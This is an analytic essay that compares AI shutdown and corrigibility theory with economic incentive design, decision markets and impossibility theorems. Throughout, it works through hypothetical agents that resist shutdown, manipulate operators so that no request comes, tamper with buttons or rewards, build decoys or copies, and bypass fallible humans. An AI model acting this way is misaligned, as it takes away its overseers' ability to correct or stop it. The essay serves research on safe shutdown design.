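Carey and Everitt's proof of weak obedience (Proposition 16) rests on four assumptions. Either instruction must be possible, and shutting the agent down must do no net harm on average. The agent chooses its first step as if no shutdown request will come, and that step must still leave it able to obey one. The step must also leave the human vigilant, meaning that he or she requests shutdown whenever letting the agent continue looks worse than stopping it.

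If all four hold, designers can make the indifferent agent obey every request it receives by setting a large enough penalty for ignoring requests. Carey and Everitt call this guarantee weak because it doesn't cover requests that would never arise under the agent's plan.

The assumption that the agent can still obey shutdown commands excludes shutdown neglect. This is like insuring only houses whose owners can't remove the sprinklers. Insurers write some precautions into their policies, such as the number of fire extinguishers, but as Parra and Winter note, no car insurance policy specifies how closely the driver must pay attention. Designers could similarly check whether the agent's known subsystems obey shutdown commands, but not whether unknown ones do.

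Carey and Everitt also analyze causal indifference, a variant that the AI researcher Jessica Taylor described in 2016. The agent evaluates each plan twice, once supposing that the human tells it to continue and once supposing that the human tells it to shut down, and adds the results. It ignores its own influence on which instruction it gets. In the construction example, the safe software is worth 99 + 0 = 99 and the ordinary software 100 − 100 = 0, so the agent writes the safe version even if the human is very unlikely to press the button. Lying would lower its score by 0.5 without any benefit.

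Their Proposition 17 shows that causal indifference needs a much weaker assumption about the ability to obey, namely that the agent has at least one plan under which it would obey. Designers can write a utility function that counts a shutdown-button press that never happens, but an insurer can't copy this directly because a homeowner suffers a loss only in a real fire. The nearest equivalent in insurance is a lower premium for a house with sprinklers. This rewards care even if there is no fire, but only if the insurer can observe the sprinklers.

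Neither kind of indifference ensures that the human stays vigilant. In an example by Carey and Everitt, the human wants the agent to shut down half the time and will ask it to, but may fail to ask if the agent manipulates them. Manipulation also brings the agent a small benefit of its own. Agents of both kinds manipulate the human to get that benefit, then obey whatever instruction they receive. The human's expected utility is −1/4, worse than the zero from shutting the agent down. The agent has no motive to change the human's request, but it disregards the effect of its actions on that request, much as the insured homeowner disregards the effect of carelessness on the insurer.

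### Pressing the button after bad news

Soares and colleagues illustrate the second failure with a coin toss. The agent gets a normal utility of 10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can watch the toss, or first build a small mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. We assume that nobody else presses the button.

An agent with the correction term values each option at the normal utility it expects given no press. If it only watches, that utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The correction term then makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though doing so doesn't make heads more likely.

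The effect grows with the size of the gamble. Suppose the agent can keep a sure 100 or stake it on a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000. The gamble is worth only 10 on average, but if the agent can arrange a button press whenever it loses, it values the gamble at 10,000.

Conversely, if the operators tend to press the button when something happens that the agent considers very good, the agent has a reason to change the operators. Soares and colleagues compare the agent's reasoning to evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it would indicate about the world. The philosopher David Lewis criticized that theory for promoting an irrational policy of managing the news.

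Insurers would recognize part of this behavior. If the coin lands tails, running is worth nothing to the agent but a press still brings compensation, so the agent is like the owner of a worthless building with a valuable fire policy. Parra and Winter limit insurance payments to the size of the loss because a customer who gains from a loss may cause one.

Overinsurance explains only half of the gain in the coin example. Suppose the agent's payoff after a press is fixed at 5, the value of watching the toss. With the arm, the agent gets 10 after heads and 5 after tails, or 7.5 on average. The other 2.5 arises because the correction term sets the compensation equal to the average over cases without a press, and the arm removes the bad cases from that average. An insurance policy would have the same flaw if it paid the average value of all the buildings still standing, since burning down a worthless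 one would raise the payment.

An insurer can avoid both problems by paying what the particular building was worth. The equivalent for the agent is compensation based on what it would have received in the actual situation if nobody had pressed the button. After tails, that is zero. Building the arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 to the agent, the same as watching, so the agent has no reason to build it. Bob's contract for his walk to Tower Bridge worked this way, because his extra pay depended on where he was when someone pressed the button. Soares and colleagues suggest that reasoning about what would have happened might solve the problem, but they leave the details to later work. This compensation is still full insurance, so it would not prevent shutdown neglect.

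### Forecasters who steer the decision

Managing the news also resembles a problem with decision markets, which Hanson proposed as a way to choose between options. Experts forecast what would happen under each option, and the decision maker picks the one with the best forecast. The market can then reward only the forecasts for the chosen option, because nobody finds out what the others would have led to.

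Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager who has to hire one of two software developers. The market forecast is a 60 percent chance that developer A would finish a project on time and an 80 percent chance that developer B would. An expert believes the correct figures are 70 and 80 percent. If the expert says so, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing for improving the forecast about A. If the expert pushes the forecast for B below 70 percent, the manager hires A. The expert then earns a reward for the better forecast about A, and the lie about B is never scored.

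Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first formalized this problem. They showed that when the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honest forecasting the best strategy for every expert in a market. But an expert advising alone can have an incentive to reveal the best option. Their work and the paper by Chen and colleagues both predate the 2015 paper on corrigibility.

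The expert and the indifferent agent both have payoffs that depend on results only in some cases, and both can influence whether those cases occur. But the expert gets nothing when the manager chooses the other option, whereas the agent gets full compensation when someone presses its button. So the expert has to consider how likely the favorable case is, while the agent doesn't. If the agent also got nothing after a press, the arm would be worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, no more than watching the coin. Managing the news therefore has the same structure as manipulation in decision markets but is a different result.

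Chen and colleagues solve the experts' problem by making the choice partly random. The manager gives every option some chance of being chosen and divides the reward for a forecast by the chance of the option it concerns. Suppose the improved forecast about A is worth 10 points. If A has a 10 percent chance of being hired, the expert gets 100 points if A is hired, or 10 on average. If the expert raises that chance to 90 percent, the reward falls to about 11.1 points, which is still 10 on average. The expert no longer gains by steering the decision, and a lie about B now lowers the expert's average reward because the manager might hire B.

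Chen and colleagues describe the aim as making experts indifferent to their effect on the decision. The chance of each option drops out of the expert's calculation, just as the chance of a press drops out of the agent's in Theorem 4. The correction term does this by making the two cases equally valuable, while the scoring rule does it by paying more for less likely options.

Their Theorem 2 shows that this randomness is necessary for honesty to be each expert's only best policy. If the manager never hires A, experts get the same reward for true and false forecasts about A. The drawback is that the manager sometimes has to hire the worse developer, and making that less likely increases the possible payments without limit. If A has a 1 percent chance of being hired, the forecast worth 10 points earns 1,000 points when the manager hires A. In a later paper, Chen, Kash and Ruberry avoid random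 choice by having the decision maker ask a single expert to recommend an option.

### Triggers the agent cannot influence

Armstrong's later work on indifference also relies on chance. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event "unriggable" if its probability is the same whatever the agent does. If the agent's reward depends only on which of several unriggable events occurs, the agent can't gain by changing their odds.

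Their example is a robot at a concert that is supposed to give wristbands only to adults at the door and later sells drinks to people wearing them. A human also checks identification in 1 percent of cases. The robot loses 1 point if the check reveals a mistake and gains 1 point for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband. It loses at most 0.01 points on average by giving a wristband to someone underage, and can then sell that person a drink worth 1 point, so it gives everybody a wristband.

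One solution is to reward the robot according to who would have had a wristband if it had always asked for identification. The robot can't affect that, because it depends only on the person's age. But Armstrong and O'Rourke note that this doesn't work when people want the event to give them real control over the agent. A shutdown button that responded only to what operators would have done in a different situation would be useless.

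Their other solution is to count only sales to people the human checks at random, a selection the robot can't influence. When the robot chooses whether to give someone a wristband, it doesn't know whether that person will be checked, so it does best to treat everyone as if the sale might count.

The same method could work for a shutdown button. Suppose a random device holds the button up in 1 percent of cases and pushes it down in another 1 percent, and the agent's utility counts only these cases. When the device holds the button up, the arm can't press it, so a coin that lands tails still counts against the agent, and the gamble is worth 5 with or without the arm. When the device pushes the button down, machines that keep running count against the agent too, so it has a reason to write the safe software. If the agent can't tell whether the device or an operator pressed the button, it shuts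 down in both cases.

This is close to the remedy for decision markets. In both, the payoff depends on cases selected partly by chance, so the agent or expert has nothing to gain by influencing the selection. The manager has to adjust the expert's rewards because the expert can still change the odds, but no adjustment is needed for the agent, which can't change the odds of the random device. Chen and colleagues also cover the simpler case in which the chance of each option is fixed and an ordinary scoring rule is enough. But a manager who fixes the chances in advance can't use the forecasts to decide whom to hire, whereas operators with a random device can still shut the agent down whenever they like.

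The agent's designers also avoid the manager's costs, since they pay no monetary rewards and can leave the button alone in the other 98 percent of cases. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) describes a different problem they face. An agent that counts only rare cases ignores most of what is likely to happen and forms strange beliefs about how the button relates to the operators' intentions. For example, operators who find that the button won't go down might use bombs to stop the agent. That would almost never happen, but it could be a large part of what the agent plans for. Taylor considers telling the operators not to use bombs, but finds this brittle and unrealistic.

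## Whether the shutdown impossibility theorems repeat economic ones

Soares and colleagues showed that particular designs fail. Later researchers have tried to prove more broadly that no agent of a certain kind can be both useful and indifferent to shutdown. Economists have impossibility theorems about voting, public projects and bargaining. If the shutdown theorems were special cases of these, AI researchers could use fifty years of work on ways around them.

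### Preferences that run in a circle

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, a forum post by Audere, concerns an agent that should pursue a utility function U while staying indifferent to some event, such as a press of its shutdown button. The proof uses two conditions:

- **Sane pure bets.** If two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U.
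- **Weak indifference.** If one action has the higher expected U supposing that the event happens, and also supposing that it doesn't, the agent prefers that action, even if the two actions make the event more or less likely.

An agent that breaks the second condition accepts a loss in both cases to get the odds it prefers, just as an agent that tampers with its shutdown button does.

In the post's example, Northland and Southland are at war and one will win. The agent can bet on the result but should not care who wins. It sends its bet by courier to one of the two countries. The courier is an eloquent pacifist who urges the local king to surrender, so the country he visits has only a 10 percent chance of winning. He also charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits. A winning bet pays 1. In the table, the first letter of each action is the courier's destination and the second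 is the country the agent bets on.

| Action | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| NS | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| SS | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| SN | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

The two conditions then settle four comparisons.

1. NN and NS give Northland the same chance, and NS has the higher expected U. By sane pure bets, the agent prefers NS to NN.
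2. SS pays 0.1 more than NS whoever wins. By weak indifference, the agent prefers SS to NS.
3. SS and SN give Northland the same chance, and SN has the higher expected U. By sane pure bets, the agent prefers SN to SS.
4. NN pays 0.1 more than SN whoever wins. By weak indifference, the agent prefers NN to SN.

The agent has returned to NN, though it preferred NS at the start. No consistent ranking of the four actions satisfies both conditions, and the post shows how to build a similar case for any U that assigns different values to at least two outcomes.

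Weakening the second condition doesn't help. Suppose the agent only has to be indifferent between two actions when they have equal expected U in each case. An action with the payoffs of SS and the odds of NS has an expected U of 0.9. The agent prefers this action to NS by sane pure bets and is indifferent between it and SS, so it must prefer SS to NS, as in step 2.

A commenter on the post applies the war example to shutdown. A victory for Northland stands for the agent continuing to run. Sending the courier to Northland stands for acting in a way that looks dangerous, which will probably get the agent shut down. A bet on Northland is a long-term project that is worthwhile only if the agent keeps running, and a bet on Southland is work that people can interrupt without loss.

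An ordinary maximizer of U avoids the circle by violating weak indifference. It picks NS or SN, each worth 0.8, and pays the courier's fee to get favorable odds. An agent with the correction term instead violates sane pure bets. It considers only the case in which it keeps running, so it ranks NN first, at 1.0. In the commenter's terms, it starts a long-term project while acting in a way that gives it a 90 percent chance of being shut down. The post links this violation to the agent's willingness to bet, at any odds, that nobody will press its button.

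The commenter also doubts that designers should want sane pure bets. Suppose an AI is supposed to raise human intelligence. It can run careful trials, or it can release a virus that works faster and also makes people love the AI too much to shut it down. Both plans leave almost no chance of the shutdown button being pressed, so an AI that satisfies sane pure bets would prefer the virus, because the condition depends only on how likely a press is and not on the reason. This objection doesn't affect the proof, but it makes the conclusion less discouraging, since designers may be willing to give up part of a condition that leads an AI to prefer the virus. The post recommends looking for agents that violate one of the conditions in limited and predictable ways.

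### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley starts from weaker assumptions about rationality. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers an agent that can leave its button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These actions change only the chance of a press. His First Theorem assumes six things about the agent:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
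- It plans ahead by predicting what it would do after each action and result.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, only about what follows.
- It doesn't mind when probability shifts between prospects that it ranks equally.
- Its preferences are transitive, so they can't run in a circle.
- If it prefers one prospect to another, it prefers a greater chance of the better one.

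Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers to keep running, and to get it pressed if it prefers to shut down.

For an agent that maximizes expected utility, the result of Thornley's First Theorem follows from the incentive constraint for tampering, under which the payoffs from running and shutdown can differ by at most c/d. Manipulation is free in Thornley's setting, so c is zero and the two payoffs must be equal. Thornley reaches the same result without assuming that the agent maximizes expected utility, and to that extent the theorem generalizes a condition that economists would recognize.

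The Second Theorem concerns how often an agent will have such a preference. It adds the assumption of completeness, which means that, given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose an agent discovers facts for its owners, and can have a short or a long run in which it discovers 0 to 5 facts. It prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 3, it must prefer a long run with 4 to the short run with 3. So for each short run, there is at most one long run that the agent values equally. In at least 30 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run, the agent therefore prefers one run to the other, which gives it a reason to care when it stops.

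The Third Theorem allows for manipulation that requires a sacrifice. An agent patient enough to be useful should give up discovering 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step. Suppose it also doesn't care whether it shuts down at once or after a step in which it discovers nothing. It will then prefer discovering nothing now and 101 facts later to discovering 50 facts now and shutting down. So it will sacrifice 50 facts to prevent the shutdown, and more patient agents will sacrifice more.

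The correction term avoids these results by violating the first assumption on the list. The same shutdown is worth 100 to the agent in one situation and 1,000 in another, depending on what the agent would have obtained by continuing to run. Thornley finds some promise in this approach but cites the failures that Soares and colleagues identified. His own proposal drops the completeness assumption instead.

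### A no-go result about rewards

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a result about agents that maximize a single stream of rewards and give less weight to later ones. The agent may be unable to observe everything about its environment. Three features of that environment matter:

- A shutdown action ends the task, and the agent receives zero reward forever after.
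- A tampering action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward.
- Some states are catastrophic for people but still bring the agent positive reward.

Proposition 1 states that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 criteria in every environment of this kind. In the proof, the agent refuses to shut down whenever it expects more than zero from carrying on. It also tampers whenever it can. For example, if the largest genuine reward is 10 per step and each step counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, honest work is worth at most 100, while a tampered reward of 21 per step is worth 210. Finally, if the agent can reach a sufficiently valuable resource only by passing through a catastrophic state, it will do so.

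The first part repeats the failure of a fixed shutdown payoff, here set at zero. The second part requires that the agent can write its own reward, like an employee who can set his own bonus. A correction term that compensates the agent for whatever it loses by stopping would fix the first problem but not the second, because the agent would still have an incentive to inflate its reward while running.

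In response, Nayebi proposes five objectives in order of priority:

1. Wait for human approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch usable.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that close off future options.
5. Do the assigned task well.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of its scores, and the weights have to be far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for disobedience. Let B be the largest size of the task score, positive or negative, c the size of the smallest possible penalty for closing off options, and α₁ to α₅ the weights in order. Nayebi requires

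α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

With B = 1 and c = 0.5, for example, weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 are enough. If the agent acts without approval, it loses 20 points on the first objective and can gain at most 19 on the third, fourth and fifth together, so it waits. Theorem 1 shows that, in a game with one round, such an agent meets all the 2015 criteria except the one about successors. A later theorem covers several rounds and objectives the agent has learned imperfectly.

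An economist would recognize these inequalities as incentive constraints with a large reward for obeying. The reward outweighs the motive to disobey but doesn't remove it, so the designers must know an upper limit on what the agent could gain by disobeying. The weighted sum is also still a single number. The agent in the one-round game obeys because the sum directly rewards waiting and because no action in the game lets it rewrite the reward.

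Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these standards. This theorem does repeat an older one, though from computer science rather than economics. A program that could determine this could also solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no program can solve.

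### Three theorems from economics

Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved the best-known impossibility theorem about truthful reporting. It covers rules that pick a winner from voters' reported rankings without using chance, when voters may hold any ranking and at least three options can win. If no voter can ever gain by misreporting, the rule is dictatorial: one voter's favorite always wins. Under plurality voting, for example, supporters of a third candidate with no chance of winning can do better by voting for their second choice. The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options, where majority rule gives nobody a reason to lie, or when voters' rankings are suitably restricted. For example, if each voter wants a tax rate as close as possible to their own ideal, the rule can pick the median ideal, and nobody gains by lying.

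In the 1970s, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont studied how two or more people can use payments to decide on a public project. Each person privately knows how much they value the project, and cares about that value plus any money received or paid. The designer wants to carry out the project exactly when its total value is positive, and wants honest reporting to be best for each person whatever the others report. Green and Laffont proved that if the values can vary freely, only a family of payment rules described earlier by Theodore Groves achieves this. Under these rules, each person receives the sum of the others' reported values if the project goes ahead, plus an amount that depends only on what the others report. No rule in the family makes the payments add up to zero for every set of reports.

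For example, suppose two neighbors each value a shared improvement at either 10 or −15, and each receives an extra amount, possibly negative, that depends only on the other's report. If both report 10, they build the improvement and each also receives the other's 10, so the extra amounts must add up to −20 to balance the budget. In the other three cases they don't build, so the extra amounts must add up to zero. The extra amounts therefore total −20 across the two cases in which the reports agree, and zero across the two in which they disagree. But both totals add up the same four amounts, so the budget can't balance in every case.

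Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved a limit on trade between one buyer and one seller, each of whom privately knows what the item is worth to him. Their ranges of possible values overlap, so neither can be sure that a trade makes sense. The values are independent, and every value in each range is possible. Under these assumptions, no trading rule can meet all four of the following conditions: the item is traded whenever the buyer values it more, each party does best on average by reporting his value honestly, each is willing to take part once he knows his own value, and no outside subsidy is needed.

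If the buyer values the item at 70 and the seller at 50, an outsider could get both to report their values honestly by charging the buyer 50, paying the seller 70 and covering the difference of 20. If each value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the subsidy averages about 16.7. Without the subsidy, the best rule lets the parties trade only if the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's, so they miss some worthwhile trades.

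### Why these theorems don't reach the shutdown button

The assumptions of the economic and shutdown theorems have little in common.

| Theorem | Agents | Private types | Range of preferences | Budget balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbard and Satterthwaite | Two or more | Each voter's ranking | Any ranking of at least three options | No payments |
| Green and Laffont | Two or more | Each person's value for the project | Any value, plus money | Required |
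| Myerson and Satterthwaite | Two | The buyer's and seller's values | Overlapping ranges of values, plus money | Required |
| Circular preferences | One | None | Any U with at least two different values | No payments |
| Thornley, First Theorem | One | None | Any preferences that meet the six assumptions | No payments |
| Nayebi, Proposition 1 | One | None | Discounted sum of a single reward | No payments |

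The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem poses no obstacle when there is only one agent. A rule that gives a lone voter his favorite option is dictatorial, but he has no reason to lie and the rule overrides nobody else's preferences. Designers could count the operators as a second voter and let them alone decide whether the AI runs. This is also a dictatorship, and a shutdown button is meant to give operators that power. The AI has no reason to misreport its preferences if its vote can't affect the outcome. It may still have a reason to disable the button, but the theorem doesn't cover actions outside the voting rule.

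Green and Laffont's conflict also disappears with one agent. With no other agents' reports to depend on, the payment is a constant, which the designer can set at zero. Even with several agents, the conflict arises only because the payments leave a surplus or a deficit, and a designer who adjusts an AI's utility function instead of paying money doesn't have to balance the adjustments.

The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem seems a more promising parallel, because operators who want to stop an AI resemble a buyer and an AI that values running resembles a seller. But the correction term acts like an unlimited free subsidy from an outsider, which removes the conflict the theorem describes.

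Applied to one agent with free compensation, the three economic theorems permit everything the designer asks for, so they can't explain why a useful agent can't be indifferent to shutdown. The shutdown theorems don't imply the economic ones either. The circular preferences arise within a single agent that reports nothing to anybody, and they depend on the courier's power to change who wins the war, which has no counterpart in the economic theorems.

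### When an act changes the odds

A closer parallel comes from decision theory, which economists share with philosophers and statisticians. The statistician Leonard Savage set out the standard theory of choice under uncertainty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theory, a person chooses among acts whose results depend on the state of the world, and the choice does not influence that state. This makes it safe to follow the dominance rule, which is to choose an act if it gives a better result than the alternatives in every state.

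Dominance reasoning can fail when acts influence which state occurs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) illustrates this with a bad argument for tax evasion. On this argument, either you will go to jail for not paying your taxes or you won't, and in both cases you would be better off keeping the money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument fails because paying makes jail less likely.

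Suppose the tax is 10, jail is as bad as losing 100, and the chance of jail is 60 percent for people who don't pay and 1 percent for people who do, since courts make mistakes.

| Choice | Loss if jailed | Loss if not jailed | Chance of jail | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 110 | 10 | 1% | 11 |
| Don't pay | 100 | 0 | 60% | 60 |

Not paying taxes leaves the evader better off by 10 whether or not he is jailed, but much worse off on average, because it makes jail more likely. Weak indifference is the same dominance rule, with a press of the button in place of jail. It requires the agent to treat whatever it gives up to avoid shutdown as the evader treats his taxes, as a loss that gains him nothing.

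The circle arises only because the courier changes Northland's chance of winning, as in steps 2 and 4, where the agent prefers an action worth 0.1 on average to one worth 0.8. If every action gave Northland the same chance, weak indifference could not conflict with sane pure bets. It would follow from them, because an action that is better in both cases would also be better on average.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a theory for such cases in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). He weighted each result by its probability given the act, so his theory recommends paying the tax. The same calculation ranks NS and SN above NN and SS. An agent that follows Jeffrey's theory satisfies sane pure bets but violates weak indifference.

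The economist Jacques Drèze also dropped Savage's assumption, in work that began around 1960. A later version is titled *Decision Theory with Moral Hazard and State-Dependent Preferences* (1987). Preferences are state-dependent when the same prize is worth more in one state than in another. A shutdown button involves moral hazard, because the agent can influence whether anyone presses it. It also involves state-dependent preferences, because a factory's output may be worth a great deal to an agent with U_N and nothing to one with U_S.

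Drèze noticed that people who can influence events care about when they receive information. Suppose a runner can set her chance of winning a race anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. A coin toss decides whether she gets 100 for winning or 100 for losing. If she sees the result of the toss before the race, she can adjust her effort to match, so she expects 70. If the toss comes afterwards, she expects 50 whatever she does. Someone with no influence over the race would expect 50 either way.

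Decision theorists and economists had known for decades that judging actions case by case conflicts with judging them by their average results when actions change the odds. The forum post uses that conflict to prove that an agent can't rank its options consistently if it judges case by case to ignore its shutdown button and by average results for everything else. It is unclear whether anyone in economics had constructed the same circular ranking. Drèze wanted to describe people who influence events, whereas AI designers want an agent that chooses not to influence them.

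### Keeping the fallacy on purpose

Thornley accepts the dominance rule for this reason. His online post *The shutdown problem*, which has the same main title as his paper, describes an agent that can either leave its shutdown button alone or block it. Blocking the button takes away 1 unit of utility and reduces the chance of an early shutdown from 90 to 10 percent.

| Choice | Utility if shut down early | Utility if shut down late | Chance of early shutdown | Expected utility |
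|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 1 | 3 | 90% | 1.2 |
| Block | 0 | 2 | 10% | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer blocks the button. Thornley proposes a rule called Timestep Dominance, under which the agent compares its options separately for each possible time of shutdown and rejects any option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Leaving the button alone is better by 1 in both columns, so the agent rejects blocking it.

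Making an agent indifferent to shutdown also makes it reckless. Suppose the agent can earn 1 by working or 2 by stealing, and stealing will probably get it shut down. For any given shutdown time, stealing earns more than working, so the agent steals. Thornley argues that any shutdownable agent must have this fault if it cares only about how much money it makes and when. To such an agent, working honestly to avoid shutdown is no different from spending money to disable the button. But the agent doesn't resist shutdown, so people can shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing.

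Thornley acknowledges Audere's theorem as a challenge to his proposal but thinks it can be overcome. The rule alone leaves many choices open. He and Sami Petersen mention one possible way to settle them, which is to maximize expected utility among the options that survive the dominance test. In the courier example, an agent that does this and has only two options at a time chooses NS over NN, SS over NS, SN over SS and NN over SN, so its choices form a cycle. If all four options are available, SS eliminates NS and NN eliminates SN, and the agent picks either SS or NN, each worth 0.1.

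The agent thus chooses NS over NN when those are its only options but rejects NS when SS is also available. This violates the first of Thornley's six assumptions, that a preference doesn't depend on which other options are available. Violating it does avoid the theorem, but it lowers expected utility by 0.7 here and doesn't settle how such an agent would behave if people offered it the options in sequence.

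### Preferences about obeying a request

Thorstad uses the tax argument against Thornley's later proposal to make agents neutral about how long they run. He doesn't dispute the proof of the First Theorem, but he denies that it supports the fear that a powerful AI would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe.

Thorstad begins with a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat it than not, but once someone has asked him to drop it, he prefers to drop it. Thorstad says Thornley's theorem describes only the first kind of preference, because the agent considers whether it would rather be running or shut down when nobody has asked it to do either.

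Thorstad therefore adds a stage to the model in which a person may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. The request could change the agent's decision in two ways. First, it is evidence that something is going wrong, so an agent that wants good results may expect worse ones if it carries on, and could then prefer to be shut down even if it doesn't care about manipulation as such. Second, the agent may care about respecting people's wishes. It would then distinguish between preventing a button press after a request and preventing one when nobody has asked, which violates Thornley's third assumption.

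*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* builds a request into its model from the start.

In the 2025 paper, each choice pairs a task with an instruction to shut down or not. The human sends the AI this instruction, along with information about which tasks are better. The paper also requires that preferences about tasks and preferences about shutdown not depend on each other.

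Thornley anticipated part of Thorstad's objection. He considers training an agent to dislike manipulating its button and doubts that anyone could be confident of the result. An agent punished for blocking the button might learn to avoid only that, and still mislead its operators, build a decoy button or make copies of itself that ignore the real one. Its dislike might also be too weak to stop it from taking an unusually good opportunity. Thorstad answers that designers need to train this aversion only if the agent is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore pleas to stop, and that Thornley hasn't shown this. An agent can sometimes fail to do what people want without being that indifferent to them. Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), which he revised in July 2026, the month after Thorstad's paper, still relies on agents that have no preference between runs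 of different lengths.

Thorstad is right that the theorem alone doesn't establish how dangerous AI will be. But his first remedy works only if the agent treats a request as evidence that it may be mistaken. In Carey's sign-error example, the faulty system is confident in the wrong reward and takes the risky option whatever the human recommends.

The incentive constraint exposes a gap in the second remedy, because an agent that obeys every shutdown request may still try to prevent requests. Suppose running is worth 100 to an agent if nobody asks it to stop. After a request, shutting down is worth 50 and carrying on is worth only 40, because the agent dislikes disobeying. It will obey every request it receives. But if there is a 50 percent chance of a request, and it can give up 5 units of utility to reduce that chance to 10 percent, its expected utility rises from 75 to 90. It therefore acts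 to keep people from asking. Thorstad's definition of the problem rules this out, since it requires that the agent not try to prevent requests. To meet that definition, the agent would have to respect wishes people haven't yet expressed as well as those they have.

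## What private information adds to accepting dismissal or shutdown

A request to shut down can be evidence of a problem only if the person making it knows something the agent doesn't. The 2015 model has no such differences in knowledge, but in the off-switch game the human knows more than the robot. In firms, the agent often knows more, and economists have studied how to get managers to admit that a project, or their own tenure, should end.

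### What a robot learns from its off switch

In the game designed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human. Only the human knows U, which may be negative. The robot can act at once, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either presses the off switch or lets it go ahead. The robot's goal is to maximize the human's utility, so both receive the same payoff.

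| Robot's choice | Human presses the switch | Human doesn't press it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human presses the switch only if U is negative. Theorem 1 gives the robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options:

Δ = min{P(U > 0) × E[U given U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U given U < 0]}

The first quantity is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. Neither can be negative, so the robot never does better by bypassing the human. If it thinks U could be either positive or negative, it strictly prefers to wait.

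Suppose the action has an 80 percent chance of being worth 100 and a 20 percent chance of being worth −200. Acting at once is worth 80 − 40 = 40 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 80 on average, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm, so the robot gains 40 by waiting instead of acting at once.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the decision-theory theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. The robot learns from the human's choice whether U is positive. If lightning pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from a press. Waiting would then bring U some of the time and 0 otherwise, which is never better than choosing the better of the two outright. They liken the lightning case to the 2015 results on indifference.

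The value of information also gives the robot a reason to look after its switch. If the switch in the example were broken, the robot could get at most 40, so it would give up any amount below 40 to have the switch repaired. An agent with the correction term would give up nothing for the repair.

### How much human error the robot tolerates

The robot has less reason to wait if the human makes mistakes. If the human in the same example makes the wrong choice with the same probability whether the action is good or bad, the robot has to weigh the harm the human might prevent against the good the human might block.

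| Chance that the action is harmful | Gain from asking a human who never errs | Highest error rate at which the robot still asks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 33% |
| 5% | 10 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 2 | 2% |
| 0% | 0 | 0% |

The last row corresponds to Corollary 1 of the paper. A robot that is certain of the human's preferences has no reason to bypass a perfectly rational human, but it will bypass one who might err. People sometimes want a robot to do this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

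In their own model of error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human lets an action go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

where a higher β means a less reliable human. If β is 100, the human blocks an action worth 100 about 27 percent of the time, but allows one worth −200 only about 12 percent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 54 in the first row's example, still more than the 40 from acting at once.

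Theorem 2 covers a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|P(C)

Here π′(U) measures how much the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the human's knowledge, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

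Designers could make the robot more willing to wait by exaggerating its uncertainty, but it would then choose worse actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a robot that gets a noisy indication of what its customer wants and believes the indication is noisier than it really is. The robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the facts, and the loss from exaggerating that uncertainty grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

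The game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. The value of information also gives a robot no reason to accept shutdown if it is certain of the wrong reward, as in Carey's sign-error example.

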